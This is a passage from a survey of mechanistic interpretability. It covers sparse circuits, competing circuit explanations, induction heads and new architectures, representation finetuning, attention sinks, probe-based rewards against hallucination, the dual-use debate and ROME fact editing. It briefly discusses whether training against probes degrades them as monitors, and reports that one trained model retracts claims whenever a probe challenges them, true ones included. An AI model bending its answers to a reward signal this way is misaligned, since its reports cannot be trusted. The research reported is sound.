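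In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where it decides the output. Gao sets circuits like this against the one Wang and colleagues found in 2022:

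| | Choosing between two names (2022) | Closing a string (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, an existing model | A new model, trained to have few connections |
| Circuit | 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels | 12 nodes (such as single neurons or channels) joined by 9 weights |
| MLP blocks | Not explained | Two neurons, both explained |
| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Averages over similar sentences | Averages over the whole training distribution |

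The comparison is not quite fair, because one team explained an existing model and the other built a model to be easier to explain. Gao concedes this in a footnote and guesses that the method will extend to existing models. He also assumes that the two behaviours are about equally complex. The 16-fold figure is a better guide to what sparsity achieves, because it comes from comparing models with the same loss on the same tasks. The researchers also selected the three circuits for manual interpretation based on their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day to interpret.

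Bracket counting provides better scientific evidence, because the explanation of how the model does it led to predictions. The model has to predict whether a list in a program needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages its value over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the threshold separates nested lists from flat ones. But in a nested list of 40 tokens the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly supply a single bracket. The real model did make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment also led it to close a flat list with two brackets.

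Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues had therefore predicted an error in one kind of model by studying another, which is what generalisation requires. This doesn't prove that the dense models contain the same circuit, since any mechanism that averages over the context might fail in the same way.

For more direct evidence, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's activations for quotation-mark type and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary.

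*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not the case in dense models. Since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, the scientific value of all this work depends on how much of it applies to dense models.

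### Curiosity, Galileo and AlphaZero

Gao wants understanding for the sake of safety. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, thinks it is worth having even without a use in view. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Neel Nanda's argument for pragmatic interpretability with the history of the telescope. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, in Venice, had learned to grind their finest glass into lenses and were selling spectacles, which Bau regards as pragmatic work of enormous value. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own with Murano lenses, and let the Venetian Senate see ships fifty miles away. The senators recognized its military use and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

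Bau sees a similar opportunity in artificial intelligence. People long had only one example of rational thought to study, and now they have a second, which they can take apart. They can use it to investigate what thinking, belief and meaning are, whether or not the answers are useful.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity had not been idle, since he was already working on the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and added that Copernicus's theory had shaped what Galileo was looking for. The argument then becomes more modest and more convincing, because it claims that curiosity is productive when a serious question guides it. The story is still a success chosen with hindsight, and it doesn't show how often such research leads nowhere. The spectacle trade also supplied the lenses, so a pragmatist could use the same story to support the opposing view.

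Bau considers science a less important purpose than helping people to keep learning in a world full of capable machines. He recommends *Bridging the Human AI Knowledge Gap*, a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues first released in 2023. They searched the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, for directions that represented strategic concepts. They kept only concepts that were absent from human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions.

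The study had only four players, so it is hard to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. The grandmasters also learned from positions and moves, without seeing any circuits. The study is evidence that people can acquire knowledge from inside a network, but it does not explain how the network computes its moves.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The search for "the mechanism" behind a behaviour assumes that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on a network small enough that they could try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "a or b, and not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.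 On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. When the researchers instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, both passed the usual causal test perfectly. Larger networks had more such explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

The problem extends beyond toy models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the name-choosing task in GPT-2 and searched for circuits with a penalty for overlap. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, produced the right name every time but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the total. Deleting either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, so each also looked necessary. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task, and they do not think this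 invalidates the search for circuits.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in groups of neurons. He used questions that take two steps to answer, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When he patched 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question, who the main character is, the answer changed from Scar to Simba. He then tested every subset of the 12. In 17 of the 28 combinations of model and question where patching the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure of its answer. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the threshold for "unsure" after seeing some of the data.

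In another of Yavuz's experiments, the idea that 12 neurons in a model store the capitals of countries survived one intervention but not a second. Setting the neurons to zero made the model 27% less decided about the capitals, as it would if they stored the answers. Replacing their values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they held anything about a particular capital.

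One reply is that circuits with different parts may still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits looked specialised, with different connections for different word frequencies. Yet connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging activations between frequency bands made no reliable difference. The tests can detect differences, since they did so in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The reply therefore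 holds for some tasks but can't be assumed to hold for others.

Better interventions offer a more general answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the two are the same size. But when A is set to 0 in the real system, the output still equals X, whereas the A-only circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the B-only circuit in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both components. Wang and colleagues found their backup heads by much the same method. In a large network, where a backup may operate only in certain contexts, nobody yet knows which set of interventions would be enough.

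Other researchers question whether an explanation has to be unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that sciences such as biology explain the same thing at several levels, none of which is the one true level. That is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the conflicting explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately held the level and the purpose fixed. One option they suggest is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the model well enough. That may satisfy an engineer, but it could not satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that each model has a single ideal explanation, given by the computation it performs. The computation may be unique even when shorter descriptions of it are not. Chen and colleagues selected their circuits largely for accuracy, so it is not known whether both match the steps that GPT-2 normally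 takes. Until someone checks, a scientist can justifiably claim that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour under stated interventions, but not that it is the mechanism.

### Too much for one person

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full human understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Being able to answer any particular question, given time, might be enough, but to be sure of an answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could overturn it. If the goal is only good evidence, the commenter sees little reason to call the project ambitious, and adds that effects such as self-repair make even good evidence hard to get.

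Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the question as open. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. Gao and colleagues also allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. The AlphaZero study gives the conjecture some support, since grandmasters could apparently learn concepts from a program far stronger than any human player. But the researchers had selected those concepts for being teachable, so the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

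Gao replies that full understanding may be impossible but would be valuable enough to justify the attempt. He expects progress to be cumulative. For example, an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 might reveal recurring patterns that help researchers interpret one like GPT-2. No single person has to understand everything, just as no biologist has to know all of biology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can interpret a network only to a chosen degree of precision. On this view, the commenter is right about complete understanding, but scientists can still aim for accounts that are accurate to a stated precision on stated inputs, as the account of modular addition is.

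### The science of an artefact

Some people doubt that a network is a proper object of science at all, because developers can change it in ways that Galileo could not change Jupiter's moons. They can retrain it, replace it, or design the next one differently, and a new model may be in use before anyone has finished explaining the old one. If a mechanism is obscure, these doubters would rather change it than spend years describing it.

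Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks are unusual objects, and describe interpretability as a natural science of artificial, mathematical things. Researchers can observe everything exactly and repeat every experiment, yet still not understand what they see. Nobody designed the rotations in the addition network, so no design document described them. Studying artefacts has also advanced science before. Sadi Carnot's 1824 analysis of steam engines helped to found thermodynamics, which is still in use after most of those engines have gone.

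Being able to change a network also helps scientists. Researchers ablate parts of a network to learn how it works, and Gao and colleagues went further by changing the training itself. But the objection does limit which findings are worth having. The exact list of heads in GPT-2 small will matter little once people stop using the model, whereas the discovery that models have backup components may apply to later models.

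Explaining a fault also does not fix it. Gao and colleagues understood the bracket counter well enough to predict how it would fail and then cause that failure. To repair it, they would have needed another experiment to find a change that improves how it handles long lists without harming how it handles short ones.

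## Capability enhancement as a goal

Capability enhancement is a third standard of success. Research meets it when knowledge of a network's internals leads to better performance, or the same performance with fewer resources, and developers could not have achieved this as efficiently without that knowledge. The last condition matters because models improve every year anyway through more data, more computing power, and trial and error. The explanation can be partly wrong, and nobody else has to be able to understand it, provided the model gets better. Gao and colleagues would have met this standard if they had used their account of the bracket counter to build a model that closes long lists correctly.

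### Capability and reliability

A stronger model may be able to do something new, or it may do more dependably what it could already do some of the time. Repeated attempts help to tell these apart. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.3 per attempt succeeds at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. Training that raises p to 0.6 makes the model more reliable at a problem it could already solve, while training that raises p from zero gives it a new capability.

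Hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up and presents as fact, are harder to classify. A model that gives the wrong birth date for a scientist may have learned the right one and failed to use it. Getting it to use what it learned makes it more reliable. If it never learned the date, the best it can do is say so, which makes it more trustworthy but no more knowledgeable. Orgad and colleagues list hallucination among the failures that persist as models grow, and argue that interpretability can help because ordinary tests detect such failures without explaining them.

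### From induction heads to new architectures

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Researchers at Anthropic described them in 2021, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied them at length in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a text mentions "Vera Molnar" and later repeats "Vera", and that each name is a single token:

1. At "Molnar", a head in an early layer copies in the identity of the preceding token, "Vera".
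2. At the second "Vera", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that "Vera" preceded, and finds "Molnar".
3. The induction head copies "Molnar" to the output and so raises its logit.

This works even for names that never appeared in the training data. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training, when the model also abruptly gets better at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence that the heads cause this improvement is strong for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

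Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this by carrying a summary of fixed size, the state, from one token to the next:

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ and yₜ = C xₜ,

where uₜ is the input at position t, xₜ the state and yₜ the output. In the earlier models of this kind, the learned matrices A, B and C were the same for every token. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

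yₜ = the sum over s ≤ t of C Aᵗ⁻ˢ B uₛ.

The weight on an earlier token depends only on its distance, t − s. An induction head has to find a token by what came before it, at any distance, which this kind of layer cannot do.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) set out to close this gap in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper that introduced an architecture called H3. They tested small models on two artificial tasks, one of them named after induction heads, and cited Olsson and colleagues for the idea that such tasks underlie learning from context. On the induction task, two earlier state-space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, while attention scored 100%. The researchers then designed a layer that remembers the previous token and multiplies signals together, so that it can compare tokens. Ignoring the gradual decay of the state, its output is roughly

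oₜ = the sum over s ≤ t of (qₜ · kₛ₋₁) vₛ,

where q, k and v are vectors computed from the tokens. The product qₜ · kₛ₋₁ is large when the current token matches the one just before position s, so the layer retrieves whatever followed the match. H3 scored 100% on the induction task. On ordinary web text it came close to a transformer of similar size, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer.

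Albert Gu and Tri Dao used an induction task again in *Mamba* (2023). Mamba makes B, C and the state's decay rate depend on the current token, so the model can store some tokens and ignore others. A small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task on sequences of about a million. Later commercial models, such as AI21's Jamba, combine Mamba layers with attention.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who supports interpretability work, cites H3 as a case where the discovery of induction heads led to a better model. The designers' papers support a weaker claim. Interpretability gave the designers a diagnosis and a test, but the mathematics of state-space models and the algorithms that made the new layers fast on real hardware came from elsewhere. Researchers had used a similar test, associative recall, since at least 2014, so they might have found the weakness without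 knowing about induction heads.

The test was also too easy. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with several efficient alternatives related to H3. Some of these alternatives solved the artificial tasks perfectly, yet 82% of their remaining gap with attention on real text came from failing to recall information given earlier. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled it better than an alternative with 1.4 billion. The paper introduced a harder test that required recalling many things at once, and this work led to BASED, another architecture on Potts's list.

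In an older example on that list, looking inside a model led more directly to changing it. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013) visualised what the layers of a leading image classifier responded to. They saw that the first layer captured some scales of detail poorly and that its coarse sampling of the image created artefacts in the second layer. They made the filters smaller and the sampling finer, and accuracy improved.

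### Editing representations instead of weights

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task. To avoid changing billions of weights, developers often use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed changing the activations instead, a method they called representation finetuning (*ReFT*).

Their method adapts a form of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation h:

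new h = h + Rᵀ(R s − R h),

where s is the activation from another input and the rows of R pick out the directions to be replaced. Wu and colleagues kept this formula but replaced R s with a target that training can adjust:

new h = h + Rᵀ(W h + b − R h).

R, W and b are learned during training. In a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, editing eight directions per layer requires training 32 × (2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8), or about 2.1 million, parameters. That is about 0.03% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model the researchers used. LoRA required training about 27 times as many. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, ReFT averaged 80.2% and LoRA 74.7%. On arithmetic, ReFT did worse, 42.6% against 46.9%, possibly because its edits to the prompt's activations lose influence over a long chain of reasoning.

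This is a gain in efficiency, and the formula shows that it came from interpretability. But developers can use the method without interpreting the model, because the training procedure finds the directions, and they may never learn what those directions represent. Data selection relies more on knowledge about the particular model. Orgad and colleagues cite work on robots by Agia and colleagues, who estimated how each training demonstration affected performance and matched the best existing results with 33% of the data.

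### Attention sinks and cheaper inference

When a transformer writes text, it stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token so that it need not recompute them. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 16-bit precision, this comes to

2 × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 megabytes per token,

or about 50 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. An obvious saving is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed that this fails badly as soon as the first few tokens are gone. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of a Llama 2 model, a measure of its prediction error, rose above 5,000. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it back to 5.4.

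The researchers found the reason in the attention patterns. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant, and many heads put the surplus on the first tokens, which the researchers called attention sinks. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, deleting that token multiplies all the other weights by ten. The content of these tokens hardly matters, since replacing them with four line breaks worked almost as well. By always keeping the sinks, the researchers ran models stably over four million tokens, up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at each step. The model still cannot use text it has discarded.

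OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, build a related fix into the architecture by giving each attention head a learned extra term that lets it attend to nothing. Of the examples here, attention sinks come closest to meeting the full definition, because the observation explained a failure, suggested an easy remedy and influenced later designs. The observation did not require a full account of any circuit.

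### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has a more ambitious plan for training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again without seeing what the model is learning. He wants to inspect each update during training and choose which parts of it to keep, an approach he calls intentional design.

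His example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang. Training on such texts teaches a model to calculate and also to talk like a pirate. At each token, the gradient g is the direction in which a change to the activation would alter the error fastest. To see what an update would teach, Goodfire scores each sparse-autoencoder feature by

the average over tokens of a (d · g),

where a is the feature's activation and d its direction. The features with large scores include some for arithmetic, some for pirate speech and some for irrelevant habits, such as starting sentences with "So". Another language model could then decide, from a written instruction, which of these the model should learn.

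McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because training on the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns it through other components. He says better algorithms exist but can so far shape only fairly simple behaviours. He promises that models will learn from fewer examples, which would be a gain in capability, and that training will be easier to align with human intentions, but he reports no measurements of either.

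### The hallucination experiment

In Goodfire's first published demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, rather than choosing among parts of a gradient. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and learns to make high-scoring ones more likely. Checking facts to set the reward normally requires a person or a model with web search, which is slow and expensive.

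The researchers first had Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, write detailed answers to about 21,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about five million claims from the answers, checked them on the web and labelled 23% of them unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to locate claims and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, correct or retract it. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, score the corrections and retractions, and these scores are the main part of the reward.

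The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text that the model in training has written. That model therefore cannot raise its score by rearranging its own activations, and has to write something that the frozen copy represents as a good correction. (How far training on such signals degrades them as monitors is a separate question.)

Prasad and colleagues tested the result on 999 new questions and reported 58% fewer hallucinations. Their detailed results, averaged over three runs, show where the reduction comes from:

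| Condition | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| The same, after subtracting the errors that those insertions resolved | 7.4 | a further 13% |

Running the trained model in the ordinary way would give only the 10%. The largest share arises because an inserted correction makes the model more careful in the rest of its answer or stops it from building on the mistake. Even the untrained model made 31% fewer errors when the probes monitored it and it inserted its own corrections. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath agreed that the interventions account for much of the improvement.

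The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's written judgement. They sampled 256 responses to each flagged error from the untrained model and used each method to pick one. The probes' choices resolved 34% of the errors, and Gemma's resolved 22%. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about the quality of a correction that is missing from its ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment with the final method.

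They estimate that using Gemini to provide the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes needed about $3,800 of computing. *Features as Rewards*, a summary on Goodfire's website, puts the probes' cost lower, at about $2,500 for all of training. Goodfire also had to pay once for Gemini to check the claims used to train the probes.

Training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable at corrections it could already make occasionally. Before training, it fixed 4% of the flagged errors at the first attempt, and 14% when the probes chose among 256 attempts. After training, it fixed about 17% at the first attempt. It also retracted statements much more often. Scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

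The headline figure of 58% obscures a weakness in the trained model, which has evidently learned to give way whenever the probe challenges it, without judging whether the challenge is right. The probe mistakenly flags about one true claim per answer. The untrained model left roughly 30% to 45% of these claims alone, while the trained model changed or retracted practically all of them. Prasad and colleagues count such changes as new errors, so the 58% already accounts for them.

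Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have repeated the experiment. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so training could have taught the model to give answers that Gemini wrongly accepts. The researchers checked samples by hand, but they work for a company that sells this kind of technology and, as the podcast's host pointed out, needs far more revenue to justify its billion-dollar valuation. The probes also resemble ordinary reward models, which developers train on labelled examples and often build on top of a language model. The main difference is that a probe is small and relies on what the model already represents.

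*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), an independent study by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, supports the general approach. It reports that training on probe scores made models less harmful and more honest. For harmfulness, this training balanced safety and usefulness better than a standard method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, with the same amount of data. This is the right kind of comparison because the standard method doesn't use the model's internals. The study did not look at hallucination.

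A follow-up from Goodfire offers a clearer gain in performance. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an image classifier on photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. The labels cannot teach the classifier to use the bird and ignore the background, because both predict the answer perfectly. The researchers added a penalty to the training error,

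total = error + λ × the average of ν²,

where ν measures how strongly the output responds to the background's direction in the activations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The classifier then reached the highest accuracy possible in that setting even on its worst group of images, such as water birds on land. People still had to tell it that the background was irrelevant, but they could do so through the model's internals without collecting new photographs.

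### How often the route pays

A list of successes cannot show how often interpretability improves models, because failed attempts are seldom published. For broader evidence, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) combined a citation network of more than 185,000 papers, built around two leading conferences on language processing, with a survey of 138 researchers and a manual review of 556 papers. It found that work on interpretability and analysis was well cited outside its own field, that many researchers considered it important for progress, and that many new methods drew on its findings. But the most influential papers from outside the field tended to cite those findings without depending on them.

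Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, interpret this evidence pessimistically. They argue that the influence is mostly conceptual and that most citations do not credit interpretability work with a change in training, architecture or evaluation. They add that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Neither figure measures how much any model improved. Citations may also understate influence, since engineers can use an idea such as the attention sink without citing its source.

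Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks sceptics are unfair and says that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts informal inspection and the work that led to better encodings of word position as interpretability "in a broad sense". Interpretability in this sense constantly helps improve capabilities, but the definition covers almost any careful engineering. There are fewer examples of such improvements if the work must involve features or circuits to count as interpretability.

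*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested features from a sparse autoencoder as rewards for a robot-control model. The features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers could also select actions that scored much higher on these features than random actions did, but the robot did not succeed more often as a result. A feature can be associated with good performance without giving developers a way to improve it, which is why the reward probes in Goodfire's experiment needed a test on new answers.

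### The dual-use worry

Three posts from 2023 argue that success of this kind could be dangerous. Nate Soares, in *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous*, supports interpretability but fears that understanding AI systems well would show developers how to make them more powerful. He wants researchers to keep such findings within a trusted group. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, doubts that the field will do much for safety and counts its usefulness to developers as one possible harm. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon, in *The Risk-Reward Tradeoff of Interpretability Research*, ask researchers to weigh the safety benefits of a project against its risk of advancing capabilities before pursuing or publishing it.

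The argument has three steps: published insights help to build more capable systems, those systems therefore arrive sooner, and safety research does not gain enough from the same insights to make up for the lost time. H3 and Mamba support the first step. The second is hard to assess because most progress comes from other sources, and Soares himself says that open work aimed directly at capabilities is the more urgent problem. The main dispute is over the third. Segerie can consistently doubt the safety benefits and fear the capability benefits, because developers can measure a model's speed immediately, but it is hard to measure whether an insight has made a future system safer.

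Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, treat better performance as a legitimate aim, alongside safety and well-founded trust. They argue that practical use is a stricter test of interpretability, because an insight that improves a model is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. They also hope interpretability will let developers narrow down possible architectures with less labour and computing power. Soares would see that as a reason for concern, and these arguments don't answer his objection about what faster progress would lead to.

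McGrath answers that his company, Goodfire, does not want to create superintelligence through AI systems that improve themselves, and that it concentrates on alignment because others seem to be racing ahead. But these intentions do not limit what others do with Goodfire's methods, and his colleague Dan Balsam described the hallucination paper in the podcast as "a bit of a recipe". Neel Nanda makes a more cautious case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but he thinks it is a mistake not to do the research that could settle the question.

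Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan had proposed a compromise in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), which was to publish most work openly but first show findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a small group of trusted people. The examples above suggest that findings can sometimes be sorted this way. A list of attention heads in GPT-2 small doesn't help anyone build a better model, whereas the attention-sink paper came with a method that developers could use immediately. Induction heads would have been much harder to sort, because they were discovered in tiny transformers in 2021 and Fu and colleagues only turned them into a design test the following year.

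## Debuggability as a goal

Debuggability prioritises finding and fixing individual faults, whereas a developer who only wants a stronger model can tolerate a fault as long as the average score goes up. Neel Somani divides debuggability into three stages: tracing a failure to a mechanism (localisation), changing that mechanism predictably (intervention), and proving that the result holds throughout a bounded domain (certification). Each stage requires more knowledge of the mechanism than the one before.

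Somani bases his goal on what engineers can prove about software. Nobody can prove that the Chrome browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, or that a patch removes a vulnerability without breaking anything else. Somani likewise doesn't try to prove that a large language model will never produce harmful output, and he doesn't expect to translate a model into one readable program or find a single true cause for each output. For him, an explanation only has to be good enough to control the behaviour on the stated inputs, and several explanations may meet that standard. The discovery that different circuits can account for the same behaviour is therefore less of a problem for his goal than for scientific understanding.

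### Tracing the failure

Let B be the unwanted behaviour, M the suspected mechanism and D the bounded domain. In its strictest form, localisation consists of two claims:

- **Coverage:** for every input in D, if B occurs, then M is active.
- **Exclusivity:** for every input in D, if M is active, then B occurs.

Somani asks that researchers be able to determine whether exceptions exist and, where possible, to produce them. A single exception refutes a claim, so a high average is not enough. Suppose that D contains the 198,000 sentences one can make from a template with 100 names and 20 places (100 × 99 × 20), and that a model picks the wrong name in 1,400 of them. A researcher suspects one attention head, which she counts as active when it puts more than half of its attention on the wrong name. Her (invented) results are:

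| | Wrong name | Right name |
|---|---|---|
| Head active | 1,390 | 60 |
| Head inactive | 10 | 196,540 |

The head's activity matches the failure in 99.96% of the sentences. But in ten sentences the model fails while the head is inactive, which refutes coverage, and in 60 it answers correctly while the head is active, which refutes exclusivity. If she disabled the head, she would have no reason to expect the ten failures to go away, and some of the 60 correct answers might become wrong.

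Exclusivity is hard to satisfy because faults often involve components that also do useful work. The bracket counter that Gao and colleagues studied averages the same signal in short lists, where it succeeds, and in long ones, where it fails, so its attention head is active even when the fault is absent. A researcher can narrow M to one state of the head, such as an average below the threshold while two brackets are open. This helps, but if she narrows M too far, it may only restate the failure. For example, "the wrong token has the highest logit" is a network state that accompanies every failure without explaining it. A useful M has to come early enough in the computation to show how the failure arises.

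Even if both claims hold, M may not cause B. A component in a late layer might activate whenever the model has selected the wrong name, without influencing the selection. Researchers therefore have to switch M off where B occurs and see whether B disappears. Ideally, they also switch M on where B does not occur and see whether B appears.

### Repairing the model

Let f be the original model and f′ the repaired one. A repair has to meet two conditions:

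- **Removal:** for every input x in D, f′(x) does not show B.
- **Preservation:** for every input x in D on which f(x) was sound, f′(x) = f(x).

An engineer can trivially satisfy removal alone by making the model output nothing, or preservation alone by changing nothing. Even together, the conditions depend on which outputs she counts as sound, and on whether "the same" means the same top token or the same probability for every token. She also has to define B broadly enough. If B is only "writes John", a repaired model that writes "the" passes the test, although the right answer was "Mary". Neither condition covers inputs outside D.

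Model editing, the study of how to change particular things a model has learned without retraining all of it, works with a looser version of these conditions. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) gives the general objective as minimising

L₁ + λL₂,

where L₁ measures how far the model is from the desired change, L₂ measures the damage to other knowledge, and λ sets the balance. An editor can then accept some damage in return for a more effective edit, which strict preservation would forbid.

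### Causal tracing and ROME

Facts are a convenient test of localisation because each has a clear right answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its activations.
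2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that encode "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

They then calculate

effect of the activation = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run.

In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Around this site, MLP blocks contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. The researchers inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

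To test this, they changed the weights of one such block. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the block's second weight matrix W as a memory. A vector k, the key, represents the subject, and the matrix returns a value v = Wk that represents what the model knows about it. The researchers get the key k* by placing the subject's name after various short random texts and averaging the resulting activations. They then search for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer but has little effect on how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, they set

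new W = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. When the new matrix multiplies k*, the fraction becomes 1 and the result is exactly v*. Any other key k receives part of the same change. If C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0), the key (0, 1) receives none of it, while the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60%. An edit can therefore leak to subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

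Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The scores below come from 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and show how often the model rated one answer as more probable than the other:

| | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in a paraphrase | True answer still preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
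| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

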